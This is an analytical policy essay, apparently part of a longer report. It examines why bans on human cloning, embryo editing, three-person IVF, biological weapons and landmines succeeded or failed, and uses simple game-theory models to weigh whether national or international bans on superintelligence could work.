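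The most likely obstacle was that nobody could yet clone a human. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its attempts to clone primates, and did not obtain stem cells from cloned monkey embryos until 2007. Hwang Woo Suk, a South Korean scientist, reported cloned human embryos in 2004, but investigators exposed the work as a fraud the following year. Mitalipov's team cloned human embryos in 2013, by the method used to clone Dolly the sheep. For Eve to have been a real clone, a small religious group would have had to be more than ten years ahead of one of the world's best laboratories and also bring a pregnancy to term.

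Technical difficulty explains the early failures well, but not why attempts did not increase once the obstacles were gone. Would-be cloners made their announcements when human cloning was probably impossible and fell silent as it became feasible. In 2018 a Chinese team announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, which showed that the technique could produce live primates. Greely knew of nobody who had since tried it on humans, or even announced a plan to, although the laws had hardly changed in two decades.

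Cloning remained dangerous enough to deter a careful doctor, but not a reckless one. The Chinese team needed about 80 cloned embryos to get six pregnancies and two live births. At that rate a clinic would need about 40 embryos for each baby, and two in three pregnancies would fail. Still, interest should have grown as animal cloning improved. Companies now clone dogs and polo ponies for customers and claim that their methods keep getting safer, yet this seems to have prompted nobody to start cloning humans.

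If professional norms prevent human cloning, the scientists best able to do it should refuse even where the law allows it. Mitalipov fits this prediction well, since he did not try to start a pregnancy although Oregon had no law on cloning. The people who did announce attempts mostly came from outside mainstream research. Lorenzi's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* reports that 63 national science academies called for a worldwide ban before one UN meeting. It is hard to separate the effect of norms from that of danger, which is one of the profession's main objections, or from that of law, since the FDA claimed authority in Oregon too. Norms also need to hold for everyone, and fear of disgrace does not stop every ambitious scientist. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed the birth of babies from embryos he had edited despite similar objections.

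This makes weak demand a better explanation for the lack of reports since 2013. In Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, Greely sees no good reason to clone people, because a clone would be a different person with the same genes. The medical reason for cloning embryos has also largely disappeared. In 2006 and 2007 researchers learned to turn ordinary skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells without using eggs or embryos, so fewer laboratories have reason to practise cloning. Scientists who want fame can now edit embryos instead, which offers more than copying an existing person.

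Still, Greely calls the absence of new attempts "a real mystery". Grieving parents might want a copy of a lost child, and some billionaires are openly pursuing immortality. Demand may be low partly because of the bans, since few people will ask for a service that no respectable clinic offers and that could send their doctor to prison.

The lack of a military or economic benefit explains the behaviour of governments better than that of individuals. If this explanation is right, states should readily renounce reproductive cloning but resist giving up anything they expect to profit from. The UN talks come close to a direct test, because reproductive and research cloning start with the same technique. Governments almost unanimously opposed cloning babies, but several with growing biotechnology industries refused to give up research cloning. This is imperfect evidence, since many people also find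 research cloning less objectionable, and Britain's envoy defended it as a source of new treatments.

The most plausible explanation is that technical difficulty prevented human cloning until at least 2013, and that lack of interest has mattered most since. Laws and norms probably helped by making an attempt riskier for anyone with a career to lose. So few people have tried that the evidence cannot show how much each factor contributed. It also cannot rule out a secret success, since a healthy cloned child would look like any other.

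### Cloning as a precedent for other technologies

People who want to halt AI development sometimes cite human cloning as proof that it can be done. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, lists human cloning among the technologies on which society has already "hit pause".

Human cloning shows that a technology can go unused for decades without a binding world treaty. In 2007 Brendan Tobin, a co-author of the United Nations University report, warned that without a ban it was "just a matter of time until cloned individuals share the planet". Almost two decades later there is still no worldwide ban and no confirmed human clone. The case also shows that countries can agree on what they want to prevent and still fail to write a treaty when some of them value another use of the same technique.

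Bans on reproductive cloning are weak evidence of whether bans can hold back a technology that many people want. Countries gave up almost nothing by outlawing reproductive cloning, whereas AI is already useful to companies, armies and ordinary people. Research cloning is a closer comparison because governments expected cures and profits from it. An attempt to ban it worldwide failed, and the research became less important mainly because scientists found an easier way to make similar cells.

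Supporters of an AI ban could reply that reproductive cloning had no industry behind it because governments acted so early. Argentina's decree came before anyone had used Dolly's method to clone a human embryo. Early bans may well have kept investors away, but low demand could also explain the lack of an industry. If the bans did prevent an industry from forming, that is an argument for banning a dangerous technology before companies depend on it. It is too late to do this for much of AI, but it may still be possible for kinds of AI that nobody has built.

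## Embryo editing and the move to permissive countries

Unlike human cloning, embryo editing has investors. Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that a child and its descendants carry the change. Most governments with a policy on it forbid using it to start a pregnancy, but one scientist has done so and several companies have hoped to do the same. Some of these companies have talked about working abroad, which makes embryo editing a better test than cloning of whether one permissive country can make other countries' bans ineffective.

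The usual plan is to inject an egg with sperm and CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen spot, then transfer the embryo to a womb about five days later. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains why most scientists consider this too risky. CRISPR may edit only some of an embryo's cells, or edit them in different ways. A laboratory can safely test only a few cells, so nobody can be sure before the pregnancy that the edit has worked. If the edit has gone wrong, the child's descendants may inherit the mistake.

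### When moving abroad pays

Regulatory arbitrage makes sense for a company only if the gain is larger than the cost of moving plus the punishment it can still expect at home. Suppose a clinic would earn G from a banned procedure and moving would cost M. If the home state has a chance p of punishing the clinic anyway, with a penalty F, moving pays when

G > M + pF

Suppose a clinic expects to earn $10 million from embryo editing, moving abroad costs $4 million, and there is a 10% chance that its home state will still impose a $20 million penalty. Moving then costs $6 million on average and leaves a profit of $4 million. If the home state can raise the chance of punishment to 40%, the average cost is $12 million and the clinic does better by obeying the law. The clinic could also break the law without moving, but the authorities are more likely to catch it at home. If the chance of punishment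 there is 70%, the expected penalty is $14 million, which is more than the clinic would earn.

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) analyses how governments and companies react to each other when rules differ between countries, mainly by describing their choices as a game. If a government decides to regulate, companies either comply or evade the rules. The government can tolerate evasion or enforce harder, for example by using the effects doctrine to extend its law abroad. A company that dislikes the result can still leave the market. The possible outcomes are no regulation, compliance, evasion by some companies, or withdrawal.

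A company that expects the government to tolerate evasion will evade the law whenever that is cheaper than complying. The threat to extend the law therefore deters evasion only if companies believe it, and few will believe that a government would go to that trouble over a handful of cases.

The game fits embryo editing well except in what happens after a provider leaves the country. People usually lose access to an AI product when the company withdraws, which at least protects them from its harms, but patients can fly to a fertility clinic that has moved abroad and come home pregnant.

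### He Jiankui and the law China lacked

He Jiankui did not have to leave China to edit human embryos. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene that helps the virus enter cells. News that twin girls had been born broke on 25 November 2018, days before a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong, where He said another woman was pregnant. More than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars signed a statement denouncing the experiment. Doctors already had other ways to stop parents passing HIV to their children, and there is no proof that the edits protect the twins.

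On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Liu (2020), in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, reports that one colleague received two years and another a suspended 18-month sentence, both with smaller fines. The three had also forged ethics documents, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*.

The court convicted them of illegal medical practice under Article 336 of China's Criminal Law because none of them had a doctor's licence. Soni (2024), in *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, argues that prosecutors could bring no other charge, since no Chinese law prohibited gene editing. An official guideline forbade altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, but guidelines are harder to enforce than laws. Prosecutors might have struggled to convict a licensed doctor who had done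 the same thing. Liu notes that the maximum sentence for similar conduct would have been 10 years in Britain and 20 in France.

China has since changed its Civil Code and Criminal Law to prohibit implanting edited human embryos in people or animals, according to Zou, Li and Tao (2025) in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. They also mention that some people see He Jiankui's case as "ethical dumping", in which researchers take experiments to countries with looser ethical rules. The term fits his case poorly, because he was a Chinese scientist working in China. The country had rules at the time, but the ethics committee that should have applied them did not.

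### Where the bans are and where they are missing

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough count of national policies. It covers 106 countries and identifies relevant laws, guidelines or treaties in 96. Of these, 75 prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none explicitly permits it. The full breakdown below combines these figures with those in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by one of the co-authors.

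| Policy | Editing embryos to start a pregnancy | Editing embryos for laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No specific policy | 18 | 56 |
| Total | 96 | 96 |

This is close to a consensus among countries that have a policy, but only 78 countries, about 40% of the world's total, have a policy on pregnancies. The count of prohibitions also includes guidelines like the one He Jiankui ignored. For some countries, such as Cyprus, *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* (2020) lists only one ban, an article of the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, the European treaty to which the cloning protocol belongs. The United Arab Emirates is one of the five countries with exceptions. As of 2020, its rule barred fertility centres from making "non-therapeutic genetic modifications" to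 eggs, which seems to leave room for therapeutic ones.

Japan relied on guidelines until 17 July 2026, when its parliament made it a crime to implant an edited embryo in a person or an animal. Offenders face up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. The law also covers embryos made from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Basic research remains legal, but researchers must submit their plans and wait 60 days, during which the government can demand changes (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026).

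The United States blocks clinical trials of embryo editing through its budget. A company that wants to test a new treatment on people needs an exemption from the FDA. For about a decade, Congress has attached a clause to its yearly spending laws that forbids the FDA to use any money to acknowledge an application involving embryos with a heritable modification. Under the clause, such an application counts as never received, so the exemption cannot take effect and a trial would be illegal however good the evidence for it. Privately funded laboratories may still edit embryos as long as nobody implants them.

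The clause works well enough in the United States, but Congress has to renew it every year. When the first company announced its plans in 2025, some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration might loosen the rules. The clause has no criminal penalty and does not mention work abroad. In the inequality, p would be low for an American company that did everything overseas.

South Africa may be the country most openly considering whether to allow heritable embryo editing. Its 2024 national ethics guidelines had a section on heritable editing, which the research ethics council withdrew in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns. A public meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 began a wider consultation but reached no decision (Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026)). The country's health law bans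 manipulating genetic material "to achieve the reproduction of a human being". The ban covers embryo editing if "reproduction" means having a child. Soni explains that if it means making a copy of somebody, the ban covers only cloning, and a research ethics committee could consider a trial of embryo editing. Soni and other South African lawyers have proposed regulating the practice instead of banning it. A country that did this would be permissive but, unlike one with no rules, could require safety evidence and keep track of the children.

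### The start-ups of 2025 and 2026

Press reports in 2025 identified three American companies that hoped to develop embryo editing for use in pregnancies. Two of them soon closed.

Bootstrap Bio, a California company, offered the prospect of taller and smarter children. Its co-founder Chase Denecke told a podcast that the company was considering trials in Próspera, a Honduran economic zone known for its loose regulation of clinical studies. The trials would have tested gene editing in adults, so his remark is weak evidence that the company planned to produce babies there. It stopped operating in late 2025.

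In August 2025, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a New York company called Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics, which said it was pushing to change the budget clause. It closed in March 2026, and Tie blamed "co-founder conflict". The Center for Genetics and Society reports that Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap cited money problems and internal conflict, so money problems probably stopped Bootstrap. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which says it will operate only in the United States. In September 2026, it was testing its technique on cells in New York (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

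Preventive, the third company, has $30 million, the largest known investment in the field (Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025)). Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company was considering experiments abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies* reports that Preventive denied working towards a baby and said it was doing only preclinical research. The company also denied a report that it had found an interested couple.

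So far, there has been more talk of moving to permissive countries than actual movement. This may not be evidence that the bans are strong, because a company gains nothing from moving before it has something to sell. Max Berry, a co-founder of another company, Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, thought the technology was three to five years from being ready. Three professional societies estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. A reckless company could move sooner than a careful one, but a company that hopes to eventually win FDA approval and American customers has reasons to stay on good terms with the regulator.

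### What happened with three-person IVF

Three-person IVF, an older procedure, gives a better idea of what happens once clinics have something to sell. Some women carry harmful mutations in their mitochondria, which produce a cell's energy and have their own DNA. A doctor moves the nucleus of the woman's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A daughter can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children, so this change is also heritable, although it does not rewrite any genes. Britain legalised the procedure in 2015, while the United States prohibits it.

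In 2016 the American doctor John Zhang used three-parent IVF for a Jordanian couple at a clinic in Mexico, and their son was born in New York (KFF Health News, *First Baby Born Using New Wave Of 'Three-Parent' IVF Technique*, 2016). Zhang had chosen a country where, in his words, "there are no rules" (Symons, *Baby born from three parent technique*). He then advertised the technique to older women with no mitochondrial disease. In August 2017 the FDA told him to stop and warned him that exporting such embryos also broke the rules. Zhang took down his company's website and said he would comply (Genetic Literacy Project, *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*). Mexican politicians also began to consider restrictions.

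The FDA succeeded with Zhang because he had a business at home to protect. It has no such leverage over clinics in Ukraine or the Philippines, and by 2026 clinics there were marketing the procedure to infertile women. One in Kyiv sells it from $7,400, according to *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about an investigation by the journal *Nature*. The evidence that the procedure helps with infertility is very weak. In a 2023 study of 25 women, six gave birth, and in a 2019 study of 30, one did. Neither study had a control group.

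Nobody has to register these births, so it is hard to tell how many families have travelled for the procedure. The Center for Genetics and Society quotes Nature as describing "a small number" of clinics, and an earlier count found at least ten babies born to apparently infertile women. But in November 2026, the centre's Emma McDonald Kennedy wrote that an investigation by the news site STAT had found clinics in countries without regulation now offering the procedure routinely. Bans in the United States and elsewhere have kept the procedure out of domestic clinics but have not prevented a market abroad.

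### Does one permissive country defeat the bans?

Fertility patients already travel abroad for treatment. Before the Russian invasion of 2022, Ukraine had an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 surrogacy contracts a year (Fortune (2024)), and the number of Americans using European fertility clinics grew by more than 37% in one year, according to KFF Health News' *High Fertility Costs Push Americans Abroad for IVF Treatment*. Many of the British scientists, clinicians and patient representatives interviewed for *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019)) expected patients to travel for embryo editing too. Lawyers call going abroad to get round a ban at home "circumvention tourism". A senior IVF doctor worried that children born after embryo editing abroad would come back to Britain and need care from the National Health Service.

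As with cloning, one permissive country is enough to defeat the aim that no edited child should exist anywhere, and that aim already failed when He Jiankui created edited babies. How well a ban protects a country's own people depends on how many of them travel abroad for editing, and for serious disease that number should be very small. Most couples at risk can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. When both parents carry cystic fibrosis, for instance, on average three in four embryos will be free of the disease. Editing is the only way to have a healthy child genetically related to both parents when every embryo would inherit the disease. Fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States fit this description, according to a 2019 estimate for 19 disorders cited by Undark. That is less than 1 in 300,000. Even if each of these couples paid $100,000, their payments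 would total under $1.2 million a year and take more than three years to cover the $4 million move in the earlier example. Sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, may have thousands of couples who would pass sickle cell disease to every embryo, though few of them could afford to travel for treatment.

Edits also spread much more slowly than a pathogen. A person with one edited copy of a gene has a one-half chance of passing it to each child. In a population of stable size, people have on average about two children who grow up to have children of their own, so the number of edited copies stays roughly constant across generations unless carriers have more surviving children than other people. A dozen edited births a year would be a serious matter for those families, and a harmful edit might be hard to trace after a few generations, but births on that scale would not threaten the population.

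This reassuring estimate may not hold, because clinics may not limit embryo editing to serious disease. Clinics first used three-person IVF for rare mutations, but soon offered it to the far larger market of women who struggle to conceive, without waiting for evidence. Berry argued in Berkeley that disease is the wrong market for embryo editing because so few couples need it, and that people really want a taller or smarter baby. Experts doubt that editing could deliver this, since hundreds or thousands of genes influence intelligence, along with upbringing. But clinics could sell it even if it didn't work. If wealthy parents believed it worked, others might feel they had to follow, and a single permissive country could then receive tens of thousands of patients.

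For now, one permissive country would weaken the bans much less than is often claimed. The stronger case for international action is how clinics in such a country would operate. Rosemann and colleagues found that British experts expected the first clinics to hide miscarriages and other bad results and to leave children without long-term monitoring. In a 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross and her co-author Emily Packard Dawson called for common scientific and ethical standards backed by credible international oversight, because commercial interest is moving faster than the basic science (described in *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026)). The World Health Organization published a framework of this kind in 2021, with registries of trials and a confidential way to report malpractice, but it is voluntary,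 so countries and clinics can ignore it. The organisation was supposed to review progress after three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found no published review by the end of 2025.

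## When restraint costs a country an advantage

A country that bans reproductive cloning gives up almost nothing, even if its neighbours allow it, because cloning abroad would not weaken its economy or defences. But if it gives up a weapon that a rival keeps, it may lose a war. This difference largely explains why governments ban some technologies on their own but hesitate to do so with others.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a problem of trust

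Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to develop a powerful new weapon. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one develops the weapon, it gets 4 because it gains power over the other, which gets 1. If both develop it, each gets 2 because both have spent a lot of money and neither has gained a lead.

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, racing gives a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if the other races, it gives 2 instead of 1. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not help much, because each country would gain by breaking it.

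Suppose the technology could also cause a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 20, whichever country is to blame. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 12% if both do. This lowers each country's average payoff by 2 if one races and by 2.4 if both do, giving the following payoffs.

| | No catastrophe possible | Shared catastrophe possible |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
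| One races | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −0.4 each |

A country whose rival holds back now gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. But if the rival races, the country still does better by racing, which gets it −0.4 instead of −1. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Neither country wants to break a promise that the other is keeping, so each needs confidence that the other will keep it. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 37.5% likely to do the same.

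### Which beliefs change the game

Racing alone is worth one point more than mutual restraint, so holding back makes sense only if the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause is more than 1. If the loss would be 20 points, the chance must be above 5%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, does a similar calculation for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at virtually everything. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, mutual restraint is stable when the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

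*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result for AI that can replace people at most or all economic and military tasks. In its model, a country that speeds up while its rival does not is more likely to build such AI first. Suppose speeding up raises its chance from 50% to 70%, and coming first is worth 80 points more than coming second. Speeding up is then worth 16 points on average. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm from a reckless race is below 16 points, and an assurance game if it is higher.

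The more a country fears coming second, the higher this threshold is, because in the model a rival that holds back may still come first. In the earlier weapon example, a rival that holds back never gets the weapon, so fear of losing doesn't change the 5% threshold. But it does mean that each country needs more assurance that the other will hold back. Suppose falling behind meant domination, so that the payoff for holding back alone was −5 instead of 1, before counting any catastrophe. Both countries would still prefer mutual restraint, but each would need to be about 87% sure that the other would hold back.

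When a rival races, a country will hold back only if joining the race would add enough danger to outweigh the benefit of keeping up. In the example, joining adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, an expected loss of 0.4, while keeping up with the rival is worth 1. A government can therefore race even if it believes a technology is extremely dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe were 90% with one racer and 92% with two, joining would still be slightly better than holding back. Abraham and colleagues assume that a second racer adds no risk, so in their model racing is always the best response to racing. They suggest relaxing this assumption in future work.

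The two countries also need to agree about the danger. Suppose one believes the figures of 10% and 12%, while the other thinks the chances are a fifth as high. The sceptical country expects 3.6 from racing alone, which is better than 3, so it races. The worried country knows this and races too.

Real races last for years, which gives each side time to react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, with a risk of disaster that grows as their technology gets further ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, the leader pauses when its technology gets too far ahead and waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress for a while, because a company that cheats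 can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### Germs and landmines

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the American military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. The United States was giving up very little, so this was not the mistake it would have been in a prisoner's dilemma. Germs are slow and hard to aim, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Much poorer countries could also afford biological weapons, so a superpower had good reason to discourage interest in them.

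The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded the weapons programme that the treaty banned. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The treaty has no inspections, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

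Soviet leaders may have wanted the advantage of being the only superpower with biological weapons, in which case American restraint made cheating more attractive. They may also have doubted that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later defected, recalled assuming that the United States was hiding a programme until he toured American sites in 1991. Earlier visits might have helped if mistrust was the main reason, but if Soviet leaders simply wanted the advantage, visits would only have confirmed that they had it. Alibek's account supports the mistrust explanation, but it is one man's memory, and officials whose budgets depended on an American threat had reason to believe there was one.

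Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons still looks sound. It had no obvious disadvantage for the United States and made the Biological Weapons Convention easier to negotiate. But it did not protect Americans from Soviet smallpox. A country that gives up a weapon on its own, even rightly, can still be exposed to other countries' stocks.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland joined and stayed in for years, even though all five border Russia, which never joined. In 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, all five gave notice that they were leaving.

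Suppose that keeping mines does a country 1 unit of harm, through accidents and the disapproval of its allies, but would prevent 50 units of harm in an invasion. Mines are then worth having if the chance of an invasion is above 2%. A government that put the chance at 1% in 2012 and 5% in 2025 would join the treaty and later leave it, even if its estimates of the harm and benefit of mines had not changed. Whether Russia has mines hardly affects this calculation, because the country's mines are meant to slow an invading army, whatever weapons it carries. A Russian promise to give up mines would therefore probably not have kept the five countries that left in the treaty.

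The exit rules also encourage countries to leave early, because a withdrawal takes effect after six months, and a country that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. Still, a border with Russia does not make withdrawal inevitable. Norway has one, though it is much shorter than Finland's, and has stayed in the treaty.

Both cases suggest that governments consider what other defenses they have when deciding whether to give up a weapon. The United States could do without biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, has fewer ways to hold off a Russian army.

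### Valuable technologies that people declined to pursue

Countries and companies sometimes pass up technologies worth a great deal of money. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases where someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but declined it because of possible harm to others. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger.

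Geoengineering has the most money at stake, with potential benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of the cost. The countries that would gain most have not pursued it, and opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. Many countries have blocked or slowed nuclear power, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first COVID-19 trial of this kind took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

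AI Impacts attributes much of this restraint to social norms, especially where regulators can enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would lose its standing among doctors and might not survive. Regulators get blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they have reason to refuse. In a young field, a few scientists can have a lot of influence. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

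Restrictions on using a technology can also stop it from improving. Until about 1970, nuclear plants were becoming cheaper as companies built more of them. Public opposition and new rules then slowed construction. With fewer plants to learn from, builders made less progress on cost and safety, which made nuclear power even less attractive.

AI Impacts admits that it is unclear who was tempted in these cases. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot sell, and an earlier vaccine might not have earned its maker much more. More importantly, unlike weapons, none of these technologies clearly gave one country power over another. French reactors did not threaten Italy, which could even buy French electricity. The cases are decent evidence that societies will forgo large sums of money, but we can learn little from them about whether a government will let a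 rival get ahead militarily. AI Impacts also notes that governments sometimes do in secret what others consider unethical, and its best example is the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### Does any country have an interest in superintelligence?

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that nobody could control superintelligence, which makes it nothing like an ordinary weapon. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) writes that "No country has an interest in any actor, including itself," building something that could overpower every government and threaten humanity with extinction. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and work towards an international ban, for which campaigners have drafted treaties. Treaty members would use export controls and sanctions to put pressure on non-members.

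The former British defence secretary Des Browne made a similar case that month in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, which does not necessarily share his views. He says that Britain cannot solve the problem alone, and asks it to begin by prohibiting the development of superintelligence on British soil and then to build a coalition of states that would prohibit it globally.

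Miotti and Browne in effect claim that racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. Whether it is depends on the odds of catastrophe. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a reckless state might gamble on a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In the game above, 5% happens to be the exact point where a country is indifferent. The supplement argues that the real odds are far worse, and that a coalition should be ready to use military force against a state that disagrees.

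The usual reply is that a lead in AI may be decisive. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024 and called an international safety treaty "fanciful". Many American politicians agree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also mentions that in 2024 a congressional advisory commission proposed an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

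*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this view in a formula where a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any country that slows down for safety therefore becomes less secure, so every country goes too fast. But the formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophe. The reason given is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a future one. That may well be how politicians think, but it does not show that racing is in their countries' interest.

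In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include both dangers. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced and none if it has been careful. For two equally matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest where small differences in capability matter a lot, their formulas imply that mutual restraint is stable if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. For a country to hold back while its rival races, that ratio would have to be about 8.9.

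A large lead can make matters worse. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning the race to superintelligence if both are careful, and losing control of it would be twice as bad as winning would be good. The leader would hold back, since it would probably win anyway, but the other country would race because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. In this model, even two countries that hold back eventually build superintelligence, but more carefully. The model therefore supports a temporary pause better than a permanent ban.

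*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the prospect of a decisive lead is a reason not to race to build superintelligence. If superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, a nuclear-armed rival might attack data centres before it was built. If the rival could steal the technology, the lead would disappear. A system that could defeat any army would also be the worst one to lose control of. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American push to get there first could prompt it to do so.

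These are good reasons not to start a race. They are less useful to a government convinced that its rival is already racing, because in the assurance game the best response to a rival that races is still to race.

Miotti's claim would be right if governments accepted his estimate of the danger, but it does not describe how they see their interests now, since the American president openly wants to win. Many AI researchers are more worried. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 of them, in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of control. A 10% chance is double the 5% threshold in the example, but a government acts on its own estimate and on its guess about what its rival believes.

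### What one country's ban could achieve

Britain has come closer than most countries to testing Browne's proposal. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures. It also rejected an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous AI, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if someone developed it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

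The government is right that a British ban would do little to reduce the danger directly. Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity, and companies overwhelmingly develop the most advanced models abroad, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. Even if Britain accounted for 4% of the danger, a ban would lower a 12% chance of catastrophe only to about 11.5%. Some of that reduction would be lost if companies moved their work abroad, and London-based Google DeepMind already has American offices.

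A ban could still help diplomatically. Britain would find it easier to ask other countries to stop if it had already done so, and it could not become a refuge for companies fleeing stricter laws elsewhere. Sobel admits in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in The House, that his bill may not produce an international agreement by itself. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has started with diplomacy instead. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, he promises to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, but he announces no ban at home.

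An American ban would matter far more, because most of the leading developers are in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one in September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to do so. According to a summary from his Senate office, the proposal includes prison sentences of up to 20 years and a commitment to work for a worldwide ban.

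If China raced regardless, the ban would lower the chance of catastrophe in the example from 12% to 10%, but the American payoff would fall from −0.4 to −1. But if the Chinese government shared the American view of the danger and could tell that the Americans had really stopped, its best reply would be to stop too, and both countries would get 3. If both countries would otherwise race, stopping first is worth the risk when there is more than a 15% chance that China would follow. If falling behind meant domination, as in the harsher version of the game, the chance would have to be above 66%.

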